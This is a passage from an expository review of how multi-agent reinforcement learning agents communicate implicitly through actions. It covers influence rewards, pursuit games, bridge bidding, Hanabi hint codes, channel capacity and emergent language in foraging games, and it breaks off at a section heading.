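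An agent that moves gives away information whether or not it has learned to, and biologists distinguish the two cases as signals and cues. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, defines a signal as an act or structure that affects other organisms' behaviour, that evolved because of those effects, and that works because the receivers' response also evolved. With a cue, only the receiver has adapted. An animal may flee from a tall predator, for example, but the predator didn't grow tall to warn it. According to *Honesty, reliability, and information content of floral signals*, a cue's signalling role is often a by-product. Smit also uses the term "coercion" for behaviour, such as a push, that evolved to affect another animal whose response is not an adaptation.

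These definitions also work for trained agents if training takes the place of evolution.

| | Did training shape the sender's behaviour because of its effect on the receiver? | Did training shape the receiver's response to that behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Yes | Yes |
| Cue | No | Yes |
| Coercion | Yes | No |

Suppose agent A in the two-room game earns a reward when it reaches the goal, and agent B learns to follow A. A's walk is then a cue. If A also learns to wait in the doorway until B has seen which way A is going, the waiting is a signal.

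A cue can turn into a signal. According to Smit, dogs first bared their teeth only to prepare for biting, and animals that noticed could get away. Selection on both sender and receiver then turned the bared teeth into a threat display. Smit thinks signals are unlikely to arise without an earlier cue, because sender and receiver would have to change at the same time. Foerster and colleagues' learning agents had the same difficulty with messages. If a receiver already responds to a cue, the sender can improve on it straight away, so agents may learn to signal more easily through movement than through an unused channel.

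### A reward for changing what others do

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) gives agents an extra reward for affecting one another's actions. Five agents share a gridworld, and each sees only the part around itself. Each agent earns its own reward of 1 for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and an agent can't harvest while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so agents that pick too many ruin the supply. In both games, an agent gains in the short run by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others, but all of them do better if everyone cooperates.

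Agent k's total reward at each step is α times its ordinary reward plus β times its influence. To calculate the influence, the training program compares agent j's action probabilities, given what k has just done, with the average of those probabilities over everything k might have done instead:

cₖ = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ Σ_ã p(aⱼ | ã, sⱼ) p(ã | sⱼ) ]

Here aₖ is k's actual action, ã runs over its possible actions, sⱼ is what j observes, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Wolff and colleagues also used.

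Suppose that, as far as a yellow agent can tell, a purple one moves up 20% of the time and otherwise stands still. Yellow goes up with probability 0.9 if purple has moved up and 0.1 if it hasn't, so its overall probability of going up is 0.26. When purple moves up, that probability rises from 0.26 to 0.9, and purple's influence is 1.32 bits. When purple stands still, it falls from 0.26 to 0.1, and the influence is 0.12 bits. The average influence, weighted by how often purple takes each action, is 0.36 bits, which is the mutual information between the two agents' actions. Jaques and colleagues prove that average influence and mutual information are equal in general.

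The calculation changes only purple's action and keeps yellow's observation and memory the same, as Lowe and colleagues' causal influence does. Purple therefore earns nothing if both agents walk towards an apple only because both can see it.

But as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out, agents earn this reward whether or not their influence benefits them or the agents they influence. They can also earn it without conveying information. In a small test world, one agent starts inside a closed box, and another can either open the box or keep eating apples. Ordinary agents never opened the box once they had finished learning, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs. Opening the box changes what the other agent can do, so in Smit's terms it is closer to coercion than to a signal, even if it is welcome.

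The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training.

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents | 89 | 485 |
| Agents with a penalty for unequal rewards (earlier work) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through actions, as each agent estimates it | 392 | 588 |

In the basic version (the third row), the training program uses the other agents' policies to calculate each agent's influence. In the last row, each agent instead learns to predict what the others will do and uses those predictions to calculate its own influence. It earns the reward only for influencing agents it can see. Every version beat the ordinary agents, but none beat the earlier work in both games.

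Jaques and colleagues also trained agents that received the others' actions as input but got no reward for influencing them. These agents did better than ordinary ones but worse than the influence agents, so knowing what others are doing explains only part of the improvement.

The totals come from the best settings found in a random search, with five runs each. They exclude Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Those runs scored very well because fewer agents were using up the apples, so a high total is weak evidence of coordination.

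The advantage may also depend on the learning algorithm. Heemskerk (2020), in *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used a different algorithm in the same two games and found no conclusive evidence that extra rewards of this general kind changed the outcome. This is weak evidence against the influence reward, because Heemskerk didn't tune the settings and the agents failed at Harvest altogether.

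### The agent that moved only for apples

Jaques and colleagues looked at high-scoring runs to see how the influence reward helped. In one Cleanup run, only the purple agent earned it. The other agents kept wandering while they waited for apples to grow, but purple stood still unless it was going to get one. At one point it set off towards an apple that the yellow agent couldn't see, and yellow's action probabilities shifted. At another point, an agent that had been cleaning the river couldn't see whether any apples had grown. Purple could see the whole apple patch and turned away from it, which indicated that there were none.

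Jaques and colleagues describe purple's movements as a binary code for the presence or absence of apples, and compare the code to the waggle dance of bees. The information was hidden from the agents that needed it, and purple's movements could convey it.

Any agent that collects apples would walk towards one, so on its own the walking is a cue. Standing still when there is no apple makes the walking more informative. Suppose there is an apple outside yellow's view 20% of the time, and purple always goes up to get it. If purple also wanders up a quarter of the time when there is no apple, yellow can be only 50% sure of an apple when it sees purple go up. Purple's movement then carries 0.32 bits about the apple on average. If purple always stands still when there is no apple, yellow can be certain, and the movement carries 0.72 bits.

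The influence reward gives purple a reason to stop wandering, since yellow will respond less to movements that carry less information. Standing still could therefore well be a signal. But an agent that leaves the cleaning to others has little to do until an apple grows, so it might stand still anyway. Jaques and colleagues don't report how often agents without the influence reward stood still, so we can't tell from this single case which explanation is right.

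The set-up also made it unusually easy for movement to carry information. The influenced agents received the purple agent's action as a direct input, even when that agent was outside their view. This input is close to an explicit channel, except that every "symbol" also moves the agent that sends it.

The influenced agents may have had another reason to respond. They also earned a reward for being influenced in the best settings for Cleanup, which had a single influencer. Yellow could therefore gain by reacting to purple's movements even if those movements carried no useful information. The best Harvest settings had three influencers and no such reward, so a code there would be stronger evidence. Jaques and colleagues report a similar effect in Harvest but don't describe it.

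This matters because of the paper's argument about its separate experiments with a message channel. In those experiments, the influence reward trained only the messages, while the listener's movements earned only the game's ordinary reward, so a listener would learn to respond only if the messages helped it. Consistent with this, agents that were more influenced by messages also earned more reward (correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest), although better training could have caused both. The argument doesn't apply to agents that earn a reward for being influenced.

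### Catching a faster evader

*Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (Grupen, Lee and Selman, 2022) studies a game in which three pursuers chase an evader. Jaques and colleagues' agents could tell each other about apples, but here each pursuer already sees everything on the map, including the position and heading of every agent. The pursuers have no message channel and are not told what their teammates intend to do next. At each step, a pursuer picks a heading and moves at full speed. The reward is 50 for a capture and -0.1 for each step without one.

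The plane wraps around, so an agent that leaves on the right comes back on the left. On an open plane, pursuers slower than the evader would get at most one chance to catch it.

The evader doesn't learn. It always picks the heading θ with the lowest value of

U(θ) = Σᵢ (1/rᵢ) cos(θ − θᵢ)

where rᵢ is the distance to pursuer i and θᵢ is the direction in which that pursuer lies. The cosine is highest when the evader heads straight for a pursuer, and closer pursuers count for more. If the pursuers are equally far away to the east, north and west, the evader runs south. If they form an equal triangle around it, the three terms cancel for every heading, and no escape route is better than any other. So slow pursuers have a chance if they surround the evader, but not if they run after it.

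Learning to do this from scratch is very hard. Slow pursuers that move at random almost never catch the evader, so they have no successes to learn from. Each pursuer also learns separately, without a central critic, while its teammates keep changing. Grupen and colleagues therefore made the task easier at first, in two ways:

- The pursuers started at 1.2 times the evader's speed. Over eight training sessions, the researchers lowered this ratio to 0.4, by 0.1 per session.
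- At the beginning of the first session, a simple rule sent each pursuer straight towards the evader. The networks learned from the resulting experience, which their learning algorithm allows even though they didn't choose the actions.

The pursuers needed both the simple rule and the gradual reduction in speed to learn. In ten runs with neither, at a fixed speed ratio of 0.7, they never earned a positive reward. With only the gradual reduction, they earned occasional rewards, but not often enough to improve, and the simple rule alone didn't help at all.

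The researchers then compared the trained team with three others.

| Team | What each pursuer takes into account | Speed ratio at which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | The evader only | 1.0 |
| Same training, but teammates hidden | Itself and the evader | 0.8 |
| Pincer, a hand-written rule for encircling | Everyone's position | 0.8 |
| Trained team | Everyone's position and heading | Still succeeds at 0.5 |

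The most useful comparison is with the team whose pursuers could not see each other. Those pursuers learned fixed roles, and each one caught the evader from the same angle every time. The pursuers in the fully trained team also had preferred angles, but they adjusted them during the chase, and seeing each other evidently helped.

This doesn't mean that they were signalling, though. If two pursuers are to the east and north of the evader, a third can see that the gap is to the south-west. It needs this information just as it would need to see a wall, and its teammates don't have to do anything to provide it.

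### What the 0.375 bits measure

Grupen and colleagues found more direct evidence by measuring instantaneous coordination, the mutual information between one agent's action and another's action at the next step. A pursuer's action determines its next position, which its teammates can see, so the researchers interpret the result as influence through position. The trained pursuers averaged up to 0.375 bits per step, while the other teams never exceeded 0.15. The trained team's score rose as its speed fell. At low speeds, nearly 30% of its steps had above-average influence, compared with 10% to 15% for the other teams.

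Grupen and colleagues conclude that the trained pursuers rely heavily on implicit signals. Following earlier work on evolving robots, they define an implicit signal as one that an agent's physical position generates and other agents detect. By this definition, any position that affects a teammate counts, so the term covers what biologists call cues as well as what they call signals.

This measure is not enough to show even a cue, because it does not hold the evader's position fixed. Two pursuers can get a high score just by following the same evader. Suppose the evader is to the left of both pursuers half the time and to the right otherwise, and each pursuer turns the correct way 90% of the time, making its mistakes independently. The two then turn the same way 82% of the time. The mutual information between their actions is 0.32 bits, more than twice the highest score of the other teams,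 although neither pursuer responds to the other. It would be 0 if it were calculated separately for each side the evader can be on.

The comparison teams rule out some of this. Pursuers that moved at random show roughly what score to expect by chance. The greedy pursuers and those with hidden teammates also followed a shared evader but scored low, so a shared evader alone doesn't always produce a high score.

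But these teams differ from the trained one in much more than whether their members respond to each other. At speed ratios below 0.8, the trained team surrounded the evader while the others failed to catch it. The evader's movements depend on where the pursuers are, so it would have behaved differently too. Some or all of the gap could come from the trained pursuers reacting more precisely to the evader.

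This happened with the greedy team, whose score rose slightly at low speeds even though each pursuer ignored the others. Grupen and colleagues call this phantom coordination. In one chase at a speed ratio of 0.4, the greedy pursuers happened to form a triangle around the evader for 60 steps. The evader zigzagged inside it, and one pursuer kept switching between left and right as the shortest way to the evader changed.

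The pincer team has the opposite problem. Its pursuers follow a rule that uses their teammates' positions at every step, but the team still scored no more than 0.15.

One pursuer can also influence another that does not see it. If pursuer 1 moves, the evader turns away, and pursuer 2 then turns to follow the evader. Pursuer 2 would do the same if pursuer 1 were invisible to it.

Describing the 0.375 bits as information that the pursuers exchange is also misleading, because after training each pursuer's heading is a fixed function of positions and headings that all of them can see. A pursuer that had learned its teammates' policies could in principle predict their next moves from the current state, much as Lowe and colleagues' agents could predict each other from the reward tables. Those moves are uncertain mainly during training, when the teammates' policies change and they explore at random.

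### How to tell a cue from a signal

An experimenter could test whether one pursuer's position is at least a cue by changing only where a teammate sees it. For example, pursuer 2 would see pursuer 1 slightly to the left of its real position, while the evader and everything else stayed the same. If pursuer 2's heading doesn't change across many such shifts, it isn't using pursuer 1's position. Jaques and colleagues' influence reward is based on the same kind of comparison, but with actions instead of positions.

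Grupen's later doctoral thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), uses a test of this kind on agents that cook together. The agents' networks must base their decisions on readable estimates, such as where a teammate is and which way it is facing. The experimenter can overwrite these estimates, and the resulting drop in performance distinguishes teams that coordinate from agents that act independently. Coordinating agents relied heavily on the direction their teammate was facing. Grupen and colleagues didn't run such a test on the pursuers.

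A positive result would still show only that pursuer 2 uses pursuer 1's position. To show that pursuer 1 is signalling, the experimenter has to find out whether it would have learned to move differently if no teammate could see it during training. Hiding pursuer 1 only after training isn't enough, because an agent with a fixed policy will go on signalling when no other agent can see it.

A test of whether pursuer 1's movements are signals could start from a fully trained team, freeze the teammates' policies and let pursuer 1 continue to learn. The teammates would see the position to which pursuer 1's old policy would have taken it, instead of its real position. They would behave as before, but nothing that pursuer 1 did could inform them. Any movement that it dropped was probably a signal, and any that it kept must serve some other purpose, provided that useless movements lose some reward.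 This is a better test than training pursuer 1 from the start with teammates that can't see it, while it can still see them. Those teammates would chase the evader differently, as the team with hidden teammates did, and pursuer 1 might change its path just to fit in with them.

Grupen and colleagues noticed that their trained pursuers occasionally moved away from the evader, apparently to keep the formation together. This movement would be a good one to test because it could inform the teammates, but it could also close a gap or make the evader turn, since the evader reacts to every pursuer's position.

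A simpler test might be enough for the purple agent in Cleanup. Lowe and colleagues scrambled messages before they arrived, and an experimenter could also scramble the actions that the other agents receive. If purple still learned to stand still, this would be a by-product of having nothing to do. If it wandered like the others instead, it had probably learned to stand still because of how that affected them. Researchers can also deliberately train agents to use ordinary actions as a code, which removes much of the doubt about why the agents perform them.

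### A scout that can only be seen

A small project gets closer to separating signals from by-products through its game design. In the blog post *Memory and Implicit Communication* (2026), developer Gabriel Keith describes a gridworld with a fast agent, the rabbit, and a slow one, the turtle. Both earn a reward when the turtle reaches a flag. Each sees only the area around itself and has its own memory, and every episode has a new map. There is no message channel, and the rabbit can't open doors, move objects or push the turtle, so it can only look around and be seen.

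The rabbit's movements can therefore affect the reward only if the turtle sees them and responds. On a map that Keith designed by hand and never used in training, the rabbit led the turtle down the right corridor by staying in its field of view. This looks more like a signal than the walking in the other experiments, because a rabbit that was only searching for the flag would have no reason to wait for the slower turtle.

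The evidence is one developer's account, with videos and reward graphs. The agents also failed on a map with closely packed corridors, where the turtle turned back just before it would have seen the flag. Keith suspects that the rabbit had learned a search pattern that confused the turtle when the corridors were so close together. If so, movements that work well for exploring a map may still guide a partner poorly.

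Three rabbits did worse than one, although more scouts should be able to cover more of the map. Keith takes this as a sign that the training method falls short. A turtle on its own did better than a turtle and rabbit trained only on this game, but worse than a pair that had also trained on three other games. Keith thinks the other games taught the agents the spatial memory they needed.

The extra training makes it harder to tell where the rabbit's behaviour came from. In one of the other games, each agent searches for a flag and earns a reward only for finding it itself. The agents grouped together anyway, and each agent's reward rose with the number of agents. When Keith steered one of them by hand, the others often followed, especially if it moved decisively. Because they had no shared reward, an agent leading the group gained nothing directly from informing the others, so its movements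 were probably a cue. The same model played both games, so the rabbit may have learned from the flag game to look for flags and stay near other agents. Training a rabbit on the same games, but with a turtle that can't see it in the scouting game, would show how much of its guiding depends on being seen.

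## Turning ordinary actions into a code

Keith's rabbit and turtle earned a reward for reaching the flag but not for informing each other. *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2020) adds a reward for informing a partner. Its method, Policy Belief Learning, is for games where each agent has private information, such as a hand of cards, and can share it only through legal moves.

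Each agent has two networks. The belief network estimates the partner's private information from the partner's past actions. The policy network chooses an action from that estimate and whatever the agent itself can see. Training runs in a loop:

1. The policy first trains as if the partner didn't exist.
2. The agents play many games with the current policy, and the program records each agent's actions and private information.
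3. The belief network learns from these records to predict the private information from the actions.
4. The belief network stays fixed while the policy trains on the game's reward plus α times a communication reward.
5. The loop returns to step 2, because the changed policy no longer fits the old estimates.

The communication reward for an action is

r_c = D_KL(x ‖ b*) − D_KL(x ‖ b′)

where x is the sender's true private information, b′ is the partner's belief after seeing the action, and b* is the partner's best belief so far. In the two-room game, B starts by giving each room a probability of ½. If a step by A raises the probability of the correct room to 0.9, A earns log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85. If the step lowers it to 0.1, A loses 2.32. Jaques and colleagues' influence reward pays for any change in what a partner does, whereas this one pays only for moving the partner's belief closer to the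 truth.

### Bids that describe a hand

The main test is the bidding in contract bridge. A bid names a number and a trump suit (or no trumps), and commits the bidder's side to winning that number of tricks plus six. Each bid must outrank the one before, and the last becomes the contract. Each agent sees its own 13 cards but not its partner's, and the opposing pair always passes. A bid gives information about the bidder's hand but also raises the contract.

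Tian and colleagues tested the agents on 30,000 new deals. Agents that ignored their partner soon stopped improving. Agents with a belief network but no communication reward learned faster than the full method at first and more slowly later. Training the belief network only once also gave worse results. Agents that could recall only the latest bid averaged 0.065 (as a fraction of the maximum score), which was higher than the starting policy's 0.038 but lower than the average for agents that could recall every bid.

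The table compares the opening bidder's average hand with the partner's estimate of it. An ace counts as 4 points, a king 3, a queen 2 and a jack 1, so a hand averages 10 points, or 2.5 per suit.

| Opening bid | Points in the named suit | Partner's estimate | Points in the whole hand | Partner's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One club | 4.8 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| One diamond | 4.4 | 4.5 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
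| One heart | 4.7 | 4.7 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| One spade | 4.5 | 4.6 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| Pass | – | – | 5.4 | 5.3 |

The bids are grounded, and on average the partner interprets them correctly. The partner also acts on them. In one deal, an agent holding only two hearts made the final bid of six hearts after its partner had bid hearts twice.

This code is less arbitrary than the symbols x and y, because a bid of one spade may become the contract, which takes good spades to make. The code probably began in the first round of training, when the policy learned which contracts tend to score well with a given hand. The agents therefore already had a reason to bid their strong suits. In Smit's terms, such bids began as cues, and later training could turn them into signals.

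Tian and colleagues also tested the communication reward on particles moving in a plane. A guide saw which of three landmarks was the listener's goal, and both agents scored higher the closer the listener got to it. With the communication reward, the guide went to the goal and the listener followed. Without it, the listener ignored the guide and went to the middle of the landmarks. This is better evidence of signalling than Mordatch and Abbeel's videos of guiding, because only the communication reward differed between the two versions.

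But the guide didn't have to invent its code, because the belief networks had learned from agents heading for their own goals. They already treated a move towards the blue landmark as evidence that blue was the goal. To signal blue, the guide only had to move like an agent with that goal.

### Actions that stand for messages

In Policy Belief Learning, the agents discover which moves make good signals. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Implicit Channel Protocol, in which designers choose these moves in advance. They reserve "scouting actions" for signaling, such as hints in a card game, which mainly change what agents can observe. These actions either don't affect the world or all affect it in the same way.

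A hint that points out a partner's blue cards shows the partner which of its cards are blue. If the agents share a code, the choice of that hint over the others can also carry a message. With k interchangeable actions, one choice can carry up to log₂ k bits. For example, if A has four ways to scout, its choice can indicate one of four rooms, which is 2 bits, regardless of what the scouting reveals.

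At each turn, an agent chooses either a regular action or the option to send information. If it chooses to send, a second part of its network picks a message, and a map shared by all the agents turns the message into a scouting action. The other agents see the action and apply the map in reverse. Wang and colleagues obtain the map in two ways:

- **Random initial map.** Before training, the program pairs each message with a scouting action at random. The agents then learn when to send each message and how to respond, with the error signal passing from receiver to sender as in Foerster and colleagues' work.
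- **Delayed map.** The agents first train with an explicit channel, which can allow more messages than there are scouting actions. The designers then remove the channel and map the messages onto scouting actions, and the agents continue training under the final rules.

With a random map, the signals are arbitrary because the program picks their forms at random. The designers have provided a channel, but message 3 has no meaning until the agents learn to use it.

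Wang and colleagues designed two games to test the method. In Guessing Numbers, three agents each have a digit that only the other two can see. On its turn, an agent either guesses its own digit or gives a public hint about another agent's. The hint shows whether one of the seven bars that form digits on a calculator display is lit. Each agent may guess only once, and each hint slightly reduces the reward.

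The bar itself gives at most 1 bit, while identifying a digit takes log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits. Agents that used only what the bars show would therefore need about ten hints for three digits. But an agent's choice among 14 possible hints (seven bars for each of two partners) can carry 3.8 bits, enough to identify a digit with one hint. Agents with a random map finished in 8.63 turns on average, compared with about 12.4 for agents trained without the protocol. Without the three guesses, that is 5.6 hints against 9.4. The agents did communicate through their choice of hint, but far below its capacity, since three hints would have been enough.

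In Revealing Goals, four agents move around a five-by-five grid whose edges wrap around. Each sees the others' goals but not its own. Instead of moving, an agent can reveal one of the four squares next to it, which shows everyone whether their goal is there. If a goal could be on any of 20 squares, a reveal that misses it rules out only one. But the directions of three reveals can form 4³ = 64 messages, enough to identify the exact square. Agents with a random mapping between messages and squares scored 2.17 times as much as agents without one.

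### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand but its own. The team builds five stacks, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or uses a token from a limited supply to give a hint. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. In a four-player game, a player has three partners and can hint at any of five colours or five numbers, which gives up to 30 possible hints, so the choice of hint can convey up to 4.9 bits.

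The best version of the protocol informs all three partners with one hint, using a trick from puzzles in which people guess the colour of their own hat. Suppose each partner needs one of eight messages, numbered 0 to 7, and the right ones are 5, 6 and 2. The sender adds these to get 13, divides by 8 and signals the remainder, 5. The second partner sees the other two partners' hands, so it can work out that their messages are 5 and 2. It subtracts their sum, 7, from the signalled 5 to get −2, then adds 8 to recover its own message, 6.

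| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| A program that searches ahead during play | 24.96 |
| Implicit Channel Protocol, delayed map with the hat code | 24.91 |
| Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder | 23.81 |
| Earlier agents that model their partners' beliefs | 19.13 |
| Average human players | about 17 |

The protocol scored a perfect 25 in 91% of games, compared with 41% for the Simplified Action Decoder. Wang and colleagues report only their best runs, so a typical run may do worse.

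Much of this code came from the designers and an algorithm rather than from play. A network first learned the game while seeing its own cards, and the algorithm used that network to sort situations into groups, with one message for each. The designers supplied the hat code, and the agents then learned how to act on the messages. The result shows how much information hints can carry, but it is little evidence of whether agents would discover such a code on their own.

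Which hint stood for which message also mattered somewhat. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the pairing, kept the messages the same and let the agents adjust their play, some pairings worked better than others. A hint still reveals cards as well as carrying a message, so it helps if those cards are useful to know.

### What a signal costs when the action also does work

Wang and colleagues leave open what to do in games without scouting actions, where a signalling move may be a worse move. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Wu, Chen and Gündüz, 2025) works out the limits of signalling in such cases. The observer sees how the world changes but not the action itself. The capacity, which is the highest rate at which the agent can send information reliably, is

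C = max over π of I(X; S⁺ | S)

Here π is the agent's policy, X is its action, S is the current state and S⁺ is the next state. I is the information that the next state gives about the action to an observer who already knows the current state. If k actions always lead to k different states, the capacity C is log₂ k. The capacity at a given level of reward is the maximum over only those policies that earn at least that much.

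One test game uses a wheel with three regions, worth 5, −5 and 0. At each step, the player spins it clockwise or anticlockwise. The wheel moves one region in that direction 80% of the time and otherwise stays put. The observer learns the direction only if the wheel moves, so a spin can carry at most 0.8 bits. The table shows results for a player who takes the worse direction with a fixed probability.

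| Probability of the worse direction | Average reward | Information per spin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 1.91 | 0.38 bits |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 bits |

The best player always takes the same action in a given region, so its actions carry no message. To signal at the full rate, the player has to give up all of its average reward. Wu and colleagues prove that the trade-off curve between reward and information is concave, so the first small reductions in reward add the most information.

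They also trained networks to send messages this way. In one game, a ball falls through a three-by-three grid and a board at the bottom moves sideways to catch it. A perfect player averages a reward of 1.66 per step. When the board always moved as intended, the agents sent one bit every five steps without errors and earned 1.5, equivalent to missing about one ball in 20. When they allowed one bit in 10,000 to be wrong, the reward was 1.6.

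The game doesn't require this loss. The board gets three moves per ball and never needs more than two to get into position. It could use the spare move to send one bit per ball, which is faster than one bit every five steps, and still catch every ball. The loss therefore comes from the learned code, perhaps because training pushed the agents to imitate a single best policy.

An agent that already acts partly at random can also signal without losing reward. In *Embedding Information in Policy Randomness* (Chen and Gündüz, 2026), the message determines the agent's otherwise random choice at each step, without changing how often it takes each action. The observer can decode the message only if it shares a sequence of random numbers with the agent.

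### Could a stranger read the code?

Wang and colleagues' agents all share one map from hints to messages, and the researchers report no games with agents from other training runs. Even if two teams used the same set of messages, two random maps of 30 hints would match on only one hint on average. An agent from another run would still see which cards a hint pointed out, but would miss the rest of the message.

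Ordinary training can also produce private codes in Hanabi. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which a hint of "blue" means "play your leftmost card". *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes a way to discourage such codes by giving each agent a different random relabelling of the game during training. One agent's blue may then be the other's red, so a code that depends on blue stops working. Some private conventions remain, however, and *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that agents trained this way still did much worse in three-player Hanabi with partners they hadn't trained with.

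In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of agent in the two-player game. They paired each agent with its training partner, with agents from other runs of the same method, with bots trained on human games, and with a bot that follows a written set of human conventions.

| Agent | Training partner | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | Bot with written conventions |
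|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with more randomness in training | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program, given the conventions | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

In the second row, agents from separate runs understood each other almost perfectly but scored under 5 with the bot that follows human conventions. A method can therefore produce the same code in every run, and that code can still be unreadable to anyone not trained with the method.

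The language models in the last two rows read the conventions and wrote programs that follow them. In the last row, a network then trained by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the program's moves. The network scored slightly higher with the convention bot than the bot does with a copy of itself (21.05). As in Wang and colleagues' method, people supplied part of the signalling code, but here other players already used that code.

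## Foraging games that test for features of human language

Hanabi agents can share a code that no outsider understands. Two agents can also work together perfectly while using different codes, if each learns to understand the other's. *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *From Grunts to Lexicons*) reports such pairs in a gridworld where every agent both moves and sends symbols.

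They tested the agents' codes for five features of human language, citing the linguist Charles Hockett's 1960 article on the origin of speech. The features are arbitrariness, interchangeability (an agent can understand the messages it produces), displacement (messages can be about things that are absent in space or time), cultural transmission and compositionality.

A lookup code is a useful baseline for these codes. It assigns each situation its own string of symbols, and the parts of a string mean nothing by themselves. If a lookup code would pass a test, passing that test is weak evidence that a code resembles language.

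### Comparing scores and remembering the order

Both games take place on a five-by-five grid with two agents and two items. Each agent knows its own position and sees the three-by-three block of squares around it. By default, it can't see its partner, whose square looks empty. But the agents can't share a square, so they can still pass some information by bumping into each other.

In the score game, each item has a score of up to 250, and each agent sees only one of the scores. Both agents must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same time. They each get a reward of 1 for success, plus a bonus for speed, and −1 for failure.

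If the agents exchange no information and all scores are equally likely, they can succeed at most half the time. They could always go to the upper item, which is the right one in half of the episodes. Or each could go to its own item if the score is above 125 and to the other item if it isn't. They would then meet only when one score is high and the other low, which also happens half the time.

In the order game, the items have no scores. The agents start on opposite sides and can't move for the first six steps. The two items appear at different times during those steps, and each agent sees only one of them appear. The agents must then pick up the items together, in the order they appeared. An agent whose item appeared at step 1 knows that it came first, but an agent whose item appeared at step 3 can be only 60% sure that it did. Messages get through only when the agents are on adjacent squares,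 by which time both items have appeared.

At each step, an agent makes a move and sends one of four symbols, which its partner receives one step later. The agents learn by proximal policy optimisation, a method that makes choices more likely if they turned out better than expected, but limits how far each update can change the policy. Training treats sending a symbol like any other action. Each agent has its own network and learns only from reward, without a central critic, whereas Mordatch and Abbeel's particles shared one network and learned through differentiable physics. After up to two billion training steps, the agents succeeded in over 95% of episodes in both games.

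### Speaking one code and understanding another

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues compared three ways of training agents for the score game.

| Training | Similarity of messages | Success with another agent | Success with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, always with each other | 0.215 | 98.7% | 6.5% |
| Two agents, also with copies of themselves | 0.598 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Three agents in changing pairs | 0.527 | 97.7% | 94.4% |

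The similarity of agents i and j is

LS(i, j) = (1/N) Σ [1 − D(Mᵢ, Mⱼ)]

where Mᵢ and Mⱼ are the strings of symbols that the agents send from the same starting situation, and the sum runs over N episodes. D is the edit distance, the number of symbols one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The strings 21130 and 21330 differ in one symbol out of five, so their similarity is 0.8. Random strings of equal length would average at least 0.25, because a quarter of the positions would match by chance.

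The first pair scored less than that but still succeeded almost every time. The researchers treat this as evidence of arbitrariness, because the agents used different forms in the same situations. But the symbols are arbitrary by design, like x and y in the two-room game, and a lookup code would be just as arbitrary. The agents may also have been sending different kinds of information. For example, one may have reported scores while the other confirmed a choice.

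The interchangeability test is more informative because agents can fail it. It divides an agent's average success with a copy of itself by its average success with others. (The paper's text gives the inverse ratio, but its formula and results use this version.) The first pair scored 0.07, the second 1.00 and the group of three 0.97.

The first pair's failure makes sense given the network's design. An agent looks up incoming symbols in its own table but chooses outgoing symbols with a separate output layer. Nothing connects the two, so an agent can send 2 for a high score and interpret an incoming 2 as a low one. The 6.5% success rate is far below the 50% that agents could reach by ignoring messages, so an agent's messages seem to have misled its copy.

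Adding a third agent helps because each pair of agents then shares a listener. Agent C has to understand both A and B, which is easier if they speak alike. The same applies to the other two pairs, so all three tend towards one code, and each agent speaks the code it has learned to understand.

The researchers also prove that A and B must have some minimum similarity. But they define that minimum as the lowest similarity to A that a partner can have and still succeed with C, so the result follows immediately from the fact that B succeeds with C. The proof doesn't establish how high the minimum is, and it could be very low if C learned to recognise who was speaking and understood each agent separately.

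In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019) had already found that two agents can each develop their own code even when they swap roles at random. In each episode, one agent saw a fruit and the other saw two tools, and they exchanged symbols until one of them picked the better tool for the fruit.

Bouchacourt and Baroni also tested whether the agents listened, using a measure similar to Lowe and colleagues' causal influence. The agents influenced each other in 78% of games when they had memory, compared with 3.8% when there was no channel. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues report no such test, although their experiment on visibility includes agents trained without messages.

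A designer can also build interchangeability into the network. In Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues' *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), each agent uses the same internal representation of a symbol for speaking and listening. Training makes a listener more likely to use the symbol it has just heard when it refers to the same object.

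A lookup code passes the test of interchangeability if both agents use the same list to send and to interpret signals. The foraging result is still interesting because, when there were three agents, they developed a common code although neither the network nor the reward required an agent to understand its own signals.

### Messages about things out of sight

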